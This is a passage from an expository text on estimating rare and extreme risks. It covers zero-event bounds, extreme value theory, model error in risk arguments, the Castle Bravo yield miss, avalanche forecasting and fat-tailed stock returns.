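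Drug researchers use this rule when a trial shows no cases of a feared side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulators ask for it even when a side effect is first found after a drug goes on sale. The review warns that the result can be paradoxical. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of up to 1 in 100, which may be far higher than the true frequency. The bound is the highest rate that fits the data, so people who read it as an estimate will often be too pessimistic.

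These bounds can also be too optimistic if the researchers did not look hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. If doctors notice only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the harm takes ten years to appear and the trial lasts one, the bound doesn't cover it.

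The rule also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. That assumption fails in Taleb's example of a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days and then killed, so the rule would not have protected it.

Finally, the bound limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. An insurer that has seen 1,000 losses, none above $1 billion, can conclude that losses above $1 billion make up less than about 0.3% of all losses. In the example above, this conclusion is right because the true share is 0.05%, but those losses still account for half of the average loss.

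### Extrapolating beyond the largest event

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observed values to larger ones not yet seen. Hydrologists and insurers have used it for decades, and some researchers now use it to forecast rare failures of AI models. Taleb, who rejects most standard statistics for fat-tailed data, makes an exception for this field.

A common way to estimate the tail from past records is the peaks-over-threshold method. Ordinary values are a poor guide to extreme ones, so the analyst discards them and fits a curve only to the values above a high threshold. The method relies on a theorem proved in the 1970s by August Balkema and Laurens de Haan, and independently by James Pickands. For nearly all distributions in common use, as the threshold rises, the distribution of the amounts by which values exceed it approaches the generalised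 Pareto family, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the ordinary values behave.

For a hypothetical river with 50 years of measurements, the steps are:

1. Choose a threshold u. If u is 4 metres, suppose that 100 floods rose above it, or two a year. A flood that lasts several days counts once, because the method needs independent events.
2. Subtract the threshold from the peak of each flood, and fit the generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It gives the probability that an excess is larger than y as (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). The scale β is a length in metres, and the shape ξ describes the tail.
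3. Calculate the return level, the height that floods exceed once in T years on average. With λ floods a year above the threshold, it is u + (β/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1].

If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, which is thin. If ξ is negative, floods have a maximum possible height, β/|ξ| above the threshold.

Suppose the fit gives β = 0.5 metres and ξ = 0.1. For the 100-year flood, λT is 200, so the return level is 4 + 5 × (200^0.1 − 1), or about 7.5 metres. The next table shows how the return level changes with ξ if β stays the same.

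| Shape ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.3 m | 6.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 0.1 | 5.7 m | 7.5 m | 9.7 m |
| 0.3 | 6.4 m | 10.5 m | 18.6 m |

With 100 floods, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11, so the data can't rule out the top or bottom row. The three rows differ by about a metre for the 10-year flood, which the record covers well, and by 12 metres for the 1,000-year flood. In a full fit, a higher ξ would usually come with a lower β, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An engineer who reports only the middle row leaves out the wide range of 1,000-year flood estimates that are consistent with the data.

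The choice of threshold also affects the result. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary high water, for which the theorem doesn't hold. If it is too high, only a handful of floods remain and the estimate of ξ becomes very unstable. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which ξ barely changes. This takes some judgement, so two competent analysts can reach different answers from the same river's records.

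The method also assumes that the process stays the same. If a city upstream paves over its fields, rain runs off faster and the 50-year record no longer shows how the river behaves. Analysts can let β change over time to follow a gradual trend, but they must then assume that the trend will continue. That assumption is much harder to justify for markets and other systems whose participants adapt than for a river.

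The sample must also contain the kind of event that matters. If all 100 floods came from rain, the fitted curve describes only floods from rain. However well it fits, it cannot be used to estimate the height of the wave that would follow the collapse of a dam upstream. The same limit applies to Sornette's dragon-kings if the record contains none. Extreme value theory extends a known process to larger sizes, so it is most useful for grey swans.

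### When the argument itself is wrong

Fitting the wrong curve can give a very precise wrong answer. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the losses a ten-sigma event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. A bell curve gives such an event a probability of about 1 in 10²³. Taleb compared this with a fat-tailed curve of the same scale, which gives 1 in 203. The partners are far more likely to have had the wrong model than such bad luck. If these two curves are the only candidates, someone who was 99.9999% sure of the bell curve before the event should afterwards give that curve a probability of about 2 in a quadrillion.

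Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning before any disaster has occurred. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they assume that their own argument is sound. Model error is the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

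The experts' report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so it would hardly change if the experts refined their estimate to one in ten billion. But the same doubts would make almost no difference to a risk of 10%.

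Ord and his co-authors use retractions in medical journals to judge whether a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is reasonable. The raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, few of which would turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. A broader definition of "flawed" raises the probability of a flaw, P(not A), but lowers the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), so both estimates must use the same definition.

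Ord and his colleagues divide the flaws in an argument into three types. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its heat before anyone knew about radioactivity. The model may leave out something that the theory covers. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, like the mix-up of imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. The chance that an argument is sound is then P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T means the theory is adequate, M means the model is adequate, and C means the calculations are correct.

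The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before a particle collider called RHIC opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Correcting a flaw can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, and in this case the new estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

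*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the odds of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN producing a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may fairly describe what the physics implies, but nobody has a record of being right often enough to justify such confidence in an argument.

### Castle Bravo

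The best-known case of a model with a missing piece is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The designers had put the maximum possible yield at 8 megatons.

Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, explains the error. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to be essentially inert. But fast neutrons from fusion also broke lithium-7 apart into helium and more tritium, and this extra fuel greatly increased the yield.

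Fallout reached the atolls of Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik, which the Americans had not evacuated beforehand. They began removing the islanders two days later. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, one of whom later died. Poor weather forecasting contributed to the disaster, along with the missing reaction.

Bravo was the first of six tests in the Castle series, and the other five allow a rough check on how unusual the error was. The table gives yields in megatons.

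| Test | Original forecast range | Range after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4–8 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5–7 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33–2.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1–6 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1–2.5 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Yankee has no original range because its device replaced another one after Bravo. Of the five devices with an original range, four had yields outside it. Lithium-7 explains the misses for Bravo and Romeo, but Union's fuel contained only about 5% of it, and Koon reportedly failed because neutrons from its first stage heated the second too early. After Bravo, the designers widened their ranges, and four of the five later yields fell inside them. The designers had learned to admit more uncertainty, but a range of 1 to 18 megatons is too wide to help much in planning an evacuation.

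These weapons were experimental, so their error rate would greatly overstate the chance of a mistake in a routine calculation, such as the load on a standard bridge. But the designers were leading physicists who knew the stakes, and they still treated a false assumption as settled.

### A guess in the last term

The formula depends on P(X|not A), which is itself a guess, because nobody can calculate what follows if an argument is flawed in some unknown way. Ord and his colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea of this number, and they present their own figures as illustrations.

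They reply that even a crude guess changes the conclusion, and that ignoring the term amounts to guessing zero. In the worked case, the total stays within twice the reported one in a billion only if the risk, given a flawed argument, is at most about one in a million. That is a strong claim about an unknown error, and it needs its own evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Neither group had large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities.

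When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument can raise the estimate far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. Critics can object that doubt could move the risk in either direction, which is true for a risk of 50%. The formula also gives no reason to avoid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, though some have complained that it does. Nobody knows a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

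Ord and his colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should be used, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

The reply is a good argument against taking the one in a billion at face value, but a much weaker argument that one in a million is the right answer. If the guess for P(X|not A) ranges from one in a million to one in ten, the total ranges from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, which is wide enough that people who would accept the lowest risk might well refuse the highest.

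Analysts can make the guess less arbitrary by asking how large the risk would have seemed before anyone made the argument. If an engineer's calculation for a new dam turns out to be worthless, the failure rate of similar dams is a sensible fallback. A new type of bomb or collider has no such record, so the risk estimate depends more on the other factor, the chance that the argument is flawed.

A second, independent argument can reduce that chance a great deal. If each of two such arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combines three arguments. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, apparently without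 harm. The third is that stable, neutral black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Such arguments give full protection only if their errors are independent. The forecasts for two different bombs, Bravo and Romeo, were both badly wrong because they left out the same reaction.

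## Snow slopes

The designers of the Castle bombs had six chances to compare a forecast with a result. Avalanche forecasters have a chance every day of the winter, and in Switzerland they can check their forecasts against well over a thousand reported slab avalanches a season. They can predict with real skill how dangerous a mountain region will be tomorrow, but nobody can predict whether a particular slope will slide at noon.

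### How a slab releases

Most avalanches that kill skiers are slab avalanches. A slab is a layer of snow whose grains stick together well enough for it to move as one piece. Beneath it lies a weak layer, often of large, poorly bonded crystals that formed on the surface before the next storm buried them. Release takes a few seconds:

1. New snow or a passing skier overloads the weak layer at one spot, and the crystals there break.
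2. The broken crystals take up less room, so the slab above them sags. As it bends, it loads the neighbouring crystals and breaks those too. In *A theoretical framework for dynamic anticrack and supershear propagation* (2023), researchers describe this spreading subsidence as a collapse wave, or "anticrack".
3. Once the crack passes a critical length, it spreads without any further help from the skier.
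4. The slab breaks free along its edges and slides, provided that the slope is steep enough for gravity to overcome friction. That usually means 30 degrees or more.

Researchers have changed their minds about what drives the crack that releases a slab avalanche. The first mathematical theory treated release as a shear failure, with the slab slipping downhill over the weak layer. Many later models attributed the crack mainly to the collapse of the weak layer, which explains how it can run across flat ground, where nothing pulls the slab sideways. Recent simulations combine the two. According to *Propagation of weak layer failure in snow slab avalanche release* (2026), collapse matters most at the start and on gentle terrain. On a steep slope, the crack can then speed up until it travels faster than shear waves in the slab ("supershear"), after which shear mainly drives it.

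A simple shear model, which leaves out the collapse, is enough to show why the crack's length matters. The weak layer no longer holds the slab above the crack, so the snow just beyond the crack's two ends has to hold it instead. Let τ be the shear stress from the slab's own weight, L the length of the crack, and Λ the distance over which the slab spreads the extra load. The stress at each end is then τ × (1 + L/2Λ). If S is the strength of the weak layer, the crack starts to run when

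L > 2Λ × (S/τ − 1).

If Λ is half a metre, a weak layer 1.6 times as strong as it needs to be to hold the slab has a critical length of 60 centimetres, and one only 1.1 times as strong has a critical length of 10 centimetres. A skier who breaks half a metre of the weak layer would release the second slope but notice nothing on the first, even though breaking another 10 centimetres would have released it too.

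The stress at the ends rises as the crack grows, so a running crack stops only when something changes. *Modeling crack arrest in snow slab avalanches* (2024) simulated two such changes, in which the weak layer gets stronger along the crack's path or the slab snaps. The more sharply the strength increased, the sooner the crack stopped. Fast cracks probably release larger areas, and once a crack is in the supershear regime, a break in the slab isn't enough to stop it. The size of the avalanche therefore depends on snow that may be far from the skier, much as a sandpile avalanche depends on grains far from the one that started it.

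### One slope and a whole region

Snow tests are a limited guide to whether a slope is safe. In 1985, a ski patroller named Karl Birkeland dug a pit near the Snowbasin ski area in Utah, tested the snow and declared the slope safe. Sohn reports in *Snowflakes and avalanches* that the slope broke as he skied down it, and the slide threatened to bury him. The snow a short way off was quite different from the snow in his pit. He could have learned more by digging more pits, but measuring the strength of the weak layer everywhere would mean digging up the slope.

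Avalanches are easier to forecast across a region than on a single slope. Suppose a region has 2,000 steep slopes, each with an independent 1% chance of sliding today. A forecaster who expects 20 avalanches will usually be close, because the number will fall between 11 and 29 on about 95% of such days. For any single slope, the forecaster can say only that it probably won't slide. That forecast is right 99% of the time, but it gives no warning to a skier on a slope that does slide.

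Real slopes share storms, wind and often the same weak layer, so they aren't independent, and the number of avalanches varies much more than this calculation suggests. But forecasters can observe these shared causes. A metre of new snow on a known weak layer raises the danger on hundreds of slopes at once, and weather stations record the snowfall. Most of what forecasters can't observe is the local variation that determines which of those slopes will avalanche.

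### How forecasters reach a danger level

Forecasters in North America work through a sequence of questions that Grant Statham and colleagues set out in *A conceptual model of avalanche hazard* (2018):

1. What type of avalanche problem is there? The model distinguishes nine, such as fresh storm slabs, wind slabs, wet slabs and "persistent" slabs on weak layers that can last for weeks.
2. Where in the terrain is it? The answer names elevations and the directions that slopes face.
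3. How likely is an avalanche? This combines how easily the snow reacts to a trigger with how widespread the problem is.
4. How big would it be? The scale of destructive size runs from slides that are relatively harmless to people to ones that could destroy a village.

A forecaster might find a persistent slab on north-facing slopes above 2,200 metres. Skiers have been triggering it in some places, and the slides are large enough to bury a person. She would probably rate avalanches there as likely.

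The last step is to turn these answers into one of five danger levels: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high (North Americans call the top level "extreme"). Statham's model gives no formula for this, so choosing a level takes judgement. The levels are also far from evenly spaced, because the likelihood, number and size of avalanches are supposed to rise faster with each level.

Schweizer, Mitterer and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the relation between avalanche occurrence and avalanche danger level* that avalanche danger can't be measured directly, so the definitions of the danger levels have stayed qualitative. They tried to quantify the levels using records from around Davos, published as *Snow avalanche data Davos, Switzerland, 1999-2019*, which cover 13,918 avalanches and 3,533 days. They found that the "many avalanches" forecasters expect at level 4 meant at least about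 10 per 100 square kilometres, and they treat even that as a lower limit because observers miss some avalanches.

The number of avalanches per day rose strongly with the danger level, but their size hardly changed. The level therefore helps skiers judge how often slopes are failing. It is much less useful to villagers in the valley, who need to know how far the worst avalanche of the day will run.

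### Forecasters against models

Avalanche forecasts are hard to check because people report avalanches but rarely report slopes that didn't slide. To address this, Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, collected records of 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches from three Swiss winters, 2022/23 to 2024/25. For comparison, they picked 709 points across Swiss avalanche terrain and recorded each forecast for those points every day, whether or not an avalanche occurred there.

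If a forecast has skill, avalanches should be more common in its high-danger classes. Suppose the top class covers 2% of the comparison points and days but contains 30% of the avalanches. Its relative event ratio is 30/2, or 15, so avalanches are 15 times as common there as on average.

Techel and colleagues compared forecasts from the national avalanche service, which now divides levels 2 to 5 into finer sub-levels, with predictions from three machine-learning models that use simulated snow layers at weather stations. One model estimates whether a skier could trigger the snow, another the chance of a natural avalanche, and the third the danger level. They used only predictions that the models had made live, on the afternoon before, and sorted them into classes the same size as the forecasters'. The table gives the results for natural avalanches.

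| Forecast | Typical rise in avalanche frequency from one class to the next | Highest class compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 2.20–2.26 times | 1,206–1,274 times |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 times | Between the two models below |
| Danger-level model | 2.0 times | 1,163 times |
| Instability model | 1.63 times | 286 times |

For avalanches that people triggered, the forecasters' typical step was 1.53 to 1.67, while the two models in that comparison managed 1.46 and 1.48.

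Techel and colleagues call the forecasters' lead small but statistically significant, except in the case of the natural-avalanche model. The claim of significance warrants some caution because their test compared 100 random resamplings of the same records for each side, and with enough resamplings almost any difference will pass such a test. Passing it doesn't show that the forecasters would lead again in another winter.

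The comparison also favored the forecasters, who could look at the models' output before they decided and had fresh avalanche reports and field observations that the models lacked. The models did well despite this disadvantage, though the danger-level model was trained on past human forecasts, so it isn't fully independent of them. Techel and colleagues conclude that Switzerland may be ready to move from mainly human to mainly machine-made forecasts, and the evidence supports this for ordinary winter days.

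The danger-level model gives probabilities only for levels 1 to 4, so it cannot forecast level 5, the highest level, which matters most to a valley. Techel and colleagues list rare and unfamiliar conditions among the problems still to be solved.

A 1,200-fold difference between the best and worst days does not settle whether a single slope will slide. If a given slope had a one in a million chance of sliding by itself on a day in the lowest class, its chance on a day in the highest would still be only about 1 in 800. The models can produce a value for any point on the map, but that value reflects regional patterns at a given elevation and aspect, and the strength of the weak layer under that point remains unknown.

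### How large avalanches get

*Power-laws and snow avalanches* (Birkeland and Landry, 2002) reports that avalanche sizes followed power laws in several groups of avalanche paths, the tracks that slides repeatedly take. Birkeland and Landry consider this pattern consistent with self-organised criticality, the sandpile mechanism, and suggest that the small and medium avalanches in a group of paths may show how often to expect large ones. For example, if 100 slides exceed one hectare and 10 exceed ten hectares over some period, then under the power law about one should exceed 100 hectares in the same period.

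*A Two-Threshold Model for Scaling Laws of Non-Interacting Snow Avalanches* (Faillettaz, Louchet and Grasso, 2004) also reports a power law for the sizes of the slab failures that start avalanches. In a sandpile, one avalanche influences the next. The snow model doesn't need this influence, as its title indicates, so the power law in snow may have another cause.

*On the Universality of Power-Law Exponents for Snow Avalanches* reports that some early investigators proposed a single exponent for snow avalanches everywhere. If they were right, planners could use the exponent from a well-recorded mountain range elsewhere. But if the share of large slides differs between places or periods, as Naisbitt, Forster and colleagues (2008) set out to investigate, planners who borrowed an exponent could badly misjudge the largest slides.

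Few single paths have enough recorded avalanches for statistics, so researchers pool the records from a whole mountain range. Sornette and Ouillon point out that a clean power law for the range could then hide dragon-kings on individual paths. Suppose slides on one path have always stopped within 1,500 metres, and one day a slide runs 2,500. This unprecedented slide would look unremarkable in a pooled record where slides elsewhere reach 3,000 metres.

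### Avalanches that change their own terrain

Christophe Ancey, who studies avalanches at the Swiss university EPFL, thinks some extreme avalanches are genuine outliers. He acknowledges in the abstract of *Are there "dragon-kings" events (i.e. genuine outliers) among extreme avalanches?* (2012) that pooled data suggest extreme avalanches belong to the same population as small ones. But a few historical disasters are very hard to reproduce with standard models unless the modeller uses parameter values far from the usual ones.

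His explanation is physical. Avalanche models treat the terrain as fixed: the slide flows over ground of a given shape and roughness. In *Les avalanches extrêmes sont-elles des horsains ?*, an article of 2011 whose title asks whether extreme avalanches are outliers, Ancey argues that a few are big enough to change those conditions. He compares them to card players who alter the rules in the middle of a game. He describes four ways in which it happens:

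- **Smoother ground.** A huge mass of snow, or an earlier slide, fills in the boulders and bends that normally slow an avalanche. In March 1923, a slide at Tours-en-Savoie in France left perhaps a million cubic metres of snow and nearly reached the river Isère. Reproducing it takes a friction value well below the accepted minimum.
- **A new route.** The avalanche leaves its usual gully and goes somewhere else.
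- **Diversion by earlier deposits.** Three large avalanches came down above Geschinen, in Switzerland, within two days in February 1999. The second left a thick deposit that split the third in two. One branch hit the seven-metre dam protecting the village, and some of the snow went over it, entered a house and killed a person.
- **Lost forest.** People at Le Tremble, in Savoie, believed that the woods above them gave protection. Avalanches cut into the trees in 1978, and in January 1981 another one devastated the forest and killed two people.

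The second mechanism produced the worst of these disasters. Avalanches that start below the Bec du Lachat, a peak near Chamonix, normally run towards the hamlet of Le Tour. In February 1999, one turned off at an old alpine pasture and headed for Montroc. The gentle, humped ground there usually stops a slide, and this one lost much of its snow and energy crossing it. At about 1,900 metres it reached steeper slopes covered in loose snow and picked up speed again. It crossed the river Arve, swept away 20 houses on the far bank and killed 12 people.

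The snowfall before the Montroc avalanche was heavy but ordinary, the kind that occurs about once every five years. A standard Swiss calculation method assumes that an avalanche is as rare as the snowfall that causes it. On that assumption, Montroc should have had such a disaster about every five years. Ancey attributes the avalanche mainly to what Paté-Cornell would call a perfect storm, a combination of poorly consolidated snow, wind and severe cold, none of them exceptional by itself.

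Most European hazard maps divide land by how often avalanches reach it and how hard they hit. A map based on slides that ran towards Le Tour gives little reason to mark houses at Montroc. Sornette and Ouillon report that the extraordinary avalanches in Ancey's review went beyond what existing zoning procedures predicted. Extrapolating a return level from the path's record wouldn't have helped, because the recorded avalanches had taken a different route.

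Ancey's case rests on examples that he chose because they were extraordinary. He wrote in 2011 that no statistical study had found a dragon-king among avalanches. One of the few studies of a single path, at Davos in 1982, fitted a thin-tailed curve to the distances that avalanches had run. He therefore has good evidence that such mechanisms operate, but almost none about how often. A sceptic could also say that a longer record at Montroc might have contained a similar avalanche, in which case the outlier only looks like one because the record is short.

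His advice for mapping still holds despite that objection. He wants engineers to ask, at each site, how an avalanche could escape the conditions that the terrain normally imposes. He thinks there are only a few ways and that most sites allow only some of them, so the task is finite. Sometimes the danger is clear beforehand. At Le Tremble, the slides of 1978 had already damaged the forest. The two people who died in 1981 had refused to evacuate, so someone had recognized the danger in time.

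### What a quiet slope teaches

A skier who crosses a slope safely learns very little about how stable it is. The snow may have been solid, or a crack under the skis may have stopped a few centimetres short of the critical length, and the skier would feel no difference.

Suppose a careful skier accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an avalanche on each descent and a reckless one accepts 1 in 100. After 100 descents, the careful skier has a 90% chance of never having triggered one, and the reckless skier has a 37% chance. A clean record is therefore only about two and a half times as likely for the careful skier. After 20 descents, the chances are 98% and 82%, so a clean record is even weaker evidence of care. Yet each day without an avalanche feels like proof of good judgement. After 1,000 descents, even the careful skier is more likely than not to have triggered at least one.

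Skiers who judge a slope safe because nothing has gone wrong before make a milder form of the turkey's mistake, since they can at least read a forecast. Experience may even increase the risk if it leads people onto steeper slopes. Birkeland, a trained patroller who had just tested the snow, told Sohn that he had let his guard down.

Researchers face the same gap. To record non-events, they need to know when someone skied a slope and nothing happened, and their main source so far is GPS tracks from ski tourers. Warnings also distort the evidence. In the Swiss data, human-triggered avalanches were relatively less common in the highest danger class, probably because many people had stayed away. Looking only at accidents could make level 4 seem safer than it is.

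### An ordinary slide and Montroc

A skier's death in a slab avalanche on a day forecast at level 3 is not a black swan, and hardly a grey one, since forecasters warn of such slides all winter. That morning's bulletin included this kind of event, probably with the type of slab and the slopes concerned. The forecasters did not badly underestimate its probability either. In the three winters that Techel and colleagues studied, observers and the public reported 386 avalanches that caught at least one person, or about 130 a year, and such slides become more common as the forecast danger rises. The skier may well have underestimated the probability after years without incident. Anyone could have known about the danger in the region, but nobody could have known that this slope would slide at that hour.

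The answers are different for Montroc. An avalanche from the Bec du Lachat was in the models, but a standard calculation on fixed terrain could not represent one that left its path and picked up speed again on the far side of a pasture. If anyone had estimated the probability for those twenty houses, the figure was probably far too low. The third question is the hardest to answer fairly. An engineer who walked the pasture and asked whether a slide could cross it might have seen the possibility, and the accounts of 1923 and 1981 showed that avalanches sometimes exceed the usual limits. But the route is much easier to pick out on a photograph taken afterwards. Montroc was a grey swan for avalanche specialists, but close to a pure black swan for the people asleep in the houses, who had no reason to study the shape of a pasture high above them.

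## Financial markets

Stock markets have far longer records than avalanche paths. The Dow Jones index alone had 28,415 daily price changes between 1896 and 2000, so researchers can say fairly precisely how often large moves occur. They know much less about when the next one will come, partly because traders, unlike snow, respond to predictions.

### The cubic law of returns

In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues studied every trade on three major American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. In price series for 1,000 companies, they found that large price changes follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 3. *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility* (Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2005) reports that this "cubic law" fits moves of 2 to 80 standard deviations. It holds for gains and losses separately, and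 in several countries.

An exponent above 2 means the standard deviation is finite, so it makes sense to measure moves in standard deviations, or "sigmas". In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed curves with exponents below 2, which have no finite standard deviation.

Under the cubic law, a move four times as large is 4³ = 64 times rarer. Gabaix (2016) points out in *Power Laws in Economics* that in a market of about 1,000 stocks, one stock moves by ten standard deviations almost every day. If returns followed a bell curve, such a move would happen in the same market about once in 260 quadrillion years.

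Gabaix and his co-authors trace the exponent to the trades of large funds. Fund sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1, so funds eight times as large are eight times rarer. Large funds limit their trades because trading moves prices against them, and in the model a fund eight times as large trades only four times as much. A trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so a trade four times as large moves the price twice as far. Price moves twice as large are therefore eight times rarer, as the cubic law states.

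*On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations*, a reply to an earlier version of this theory, disputes the square-root step. Orders have a long memory, meaning that buying tends to follow buying, and the paper argues that this invalidates the statistical analysis behind the step. This objection does not concern the measured exponent.

### Black Monday and the 25-sigma days

On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%. In August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds was down 27% since the start of the year, and David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, explained, "We were seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves ..." (quoted in Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, 2008).

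The table shows the average wait for one such day, counting 250 trading days to a year. Under both curves, a loss of more than two sigmas occurs on one day in 44.

| Event | Size in sigmas | Bell curve | Cubic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 19 October 1987, if sigma is 1% | 22.6 | 10¹¹⁰ years | 250 years |
| The same fall, if sigma is 1.187% | 19.0 | 10⁷⁸ years | 150 years |
| One of Viniar's days | 25 | 10¹³⁵ years | 340 years |

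The first row uses a round figure for daily market volatility (sigma). The second uses the value that *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) estimated from the Dow's daily returns from 2015 to 2022. Raising sigma by less than a fifth shortens the cubic law's waiting time by about 40% and the bell curve's by a factor of 10³². Nobody knows sigma precisely enough to make the bell curve's estimate useful, even to someone who believes returns follow that curve.

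Under the cubic law, a record as long as the Dow's from 1896 to 2000 has a 36% chance of containing at least one fall as large as that of 1987. Gabaix and colleagues report that the crashes of 1929 and 1987 both fit the same power law as ordinary daily returns, and they conclude that crashes may not need a special theory.

The 25-sigma days that Viniar reported are harder to judge. Dowd and colleagues argue that allowing for fat tails makes no practical difference, even if it moves the decimal point by a hundred places. But the cubic law moves it by more than 130 places, which does make a difference. Under that law, a single asset would have one 25-sigma day in 340 years, but a bank that follows 500 unrelated assets would see one about every eight months.

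The cubic law alone doesn't explain several such days in a row. If days were independent, two in succession on the same asset would occur about once in 30 million years. More likely, the bank had measured its sigma in calmer times. If volatility had then risen fivefold, each 25-sigma day was really a five-sigma day, which the cubic law produces about once in three years, and high volatility tends to last. This reconstruction is rough, because researchers established the exponent of 3 for shares and indices, and a hedge fund's strategies may have a different tail.

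### Risk from inside the market

Volatility can rise quickly because traders' actions affect other traders. In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies, from exogenous risk, which comes from outside shocks. They argue that endogenous risk does the most damage, citing the crash of 1987, the failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the dollar's collapse against the yen that October.

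*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, 2024) compares exogenous risk to roulette and endogenous risk to poker. A roulette player's bet has no effect on the ball, while a poker player's bet changes what the other players do. Most risk models treat the market as roulette, estimating volatility from past prices and assuming that the user's own trades won't affect it.

A hypothetical fund shows how this goes wrong.

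1. The fund holds $100 million in shares, and its model puts daily volatility at 1%. A rule says that the holding multiplied by the volatility may not exceed $1 million, so the fund is exactly at its limit.
2. Bad news takes 5% off share prices. The holding is now worth $95 million, and the sudden fall raises measured volatility to 1.25%.
3. The limit now allows a holding of only $80 million ($1 million divided by 1.25%), so the fund has to sell $15 million of shares.
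4. Many other funds have similar models and limits, and they sell too. Prices fall further, measured volatility rises to 1.5%, and the limit drops to about $67 million.

The loop of forced selling continues until outside buyers step in or the funds have little left to sell. Its strength depends on how many further sales each forced sale causes, just as the strength of a cascading power failure depends on how many further failures each one causes.

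Each fund in this example must sell to comply with its own rules, and none acts recklessly. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and systemic risk*, model why traders appear to become more risk-averse as markets get worse. In the example, a fund's appetite for risk never changes, but an outsider who saw it sell at ever lower prices would think its managers had become more cautious.

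The loop is dangerous only if many investors hold similar positions under similar rules. Taleb says that at least sixty people with doctorates in finance "blew up" in the same period as Long-Term Capital Management, after making similar trades with identical methods of risk management.

### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting losses in a falling market, was the rule that made investors sell together in 1987. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes how it worked. Insurers used computer models to calculate how much of a portfolio to hold in shares, reducing the amount as prices fell and increasing it as prices rose. They usually traded index futures, contracts on the future value of a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than shares.

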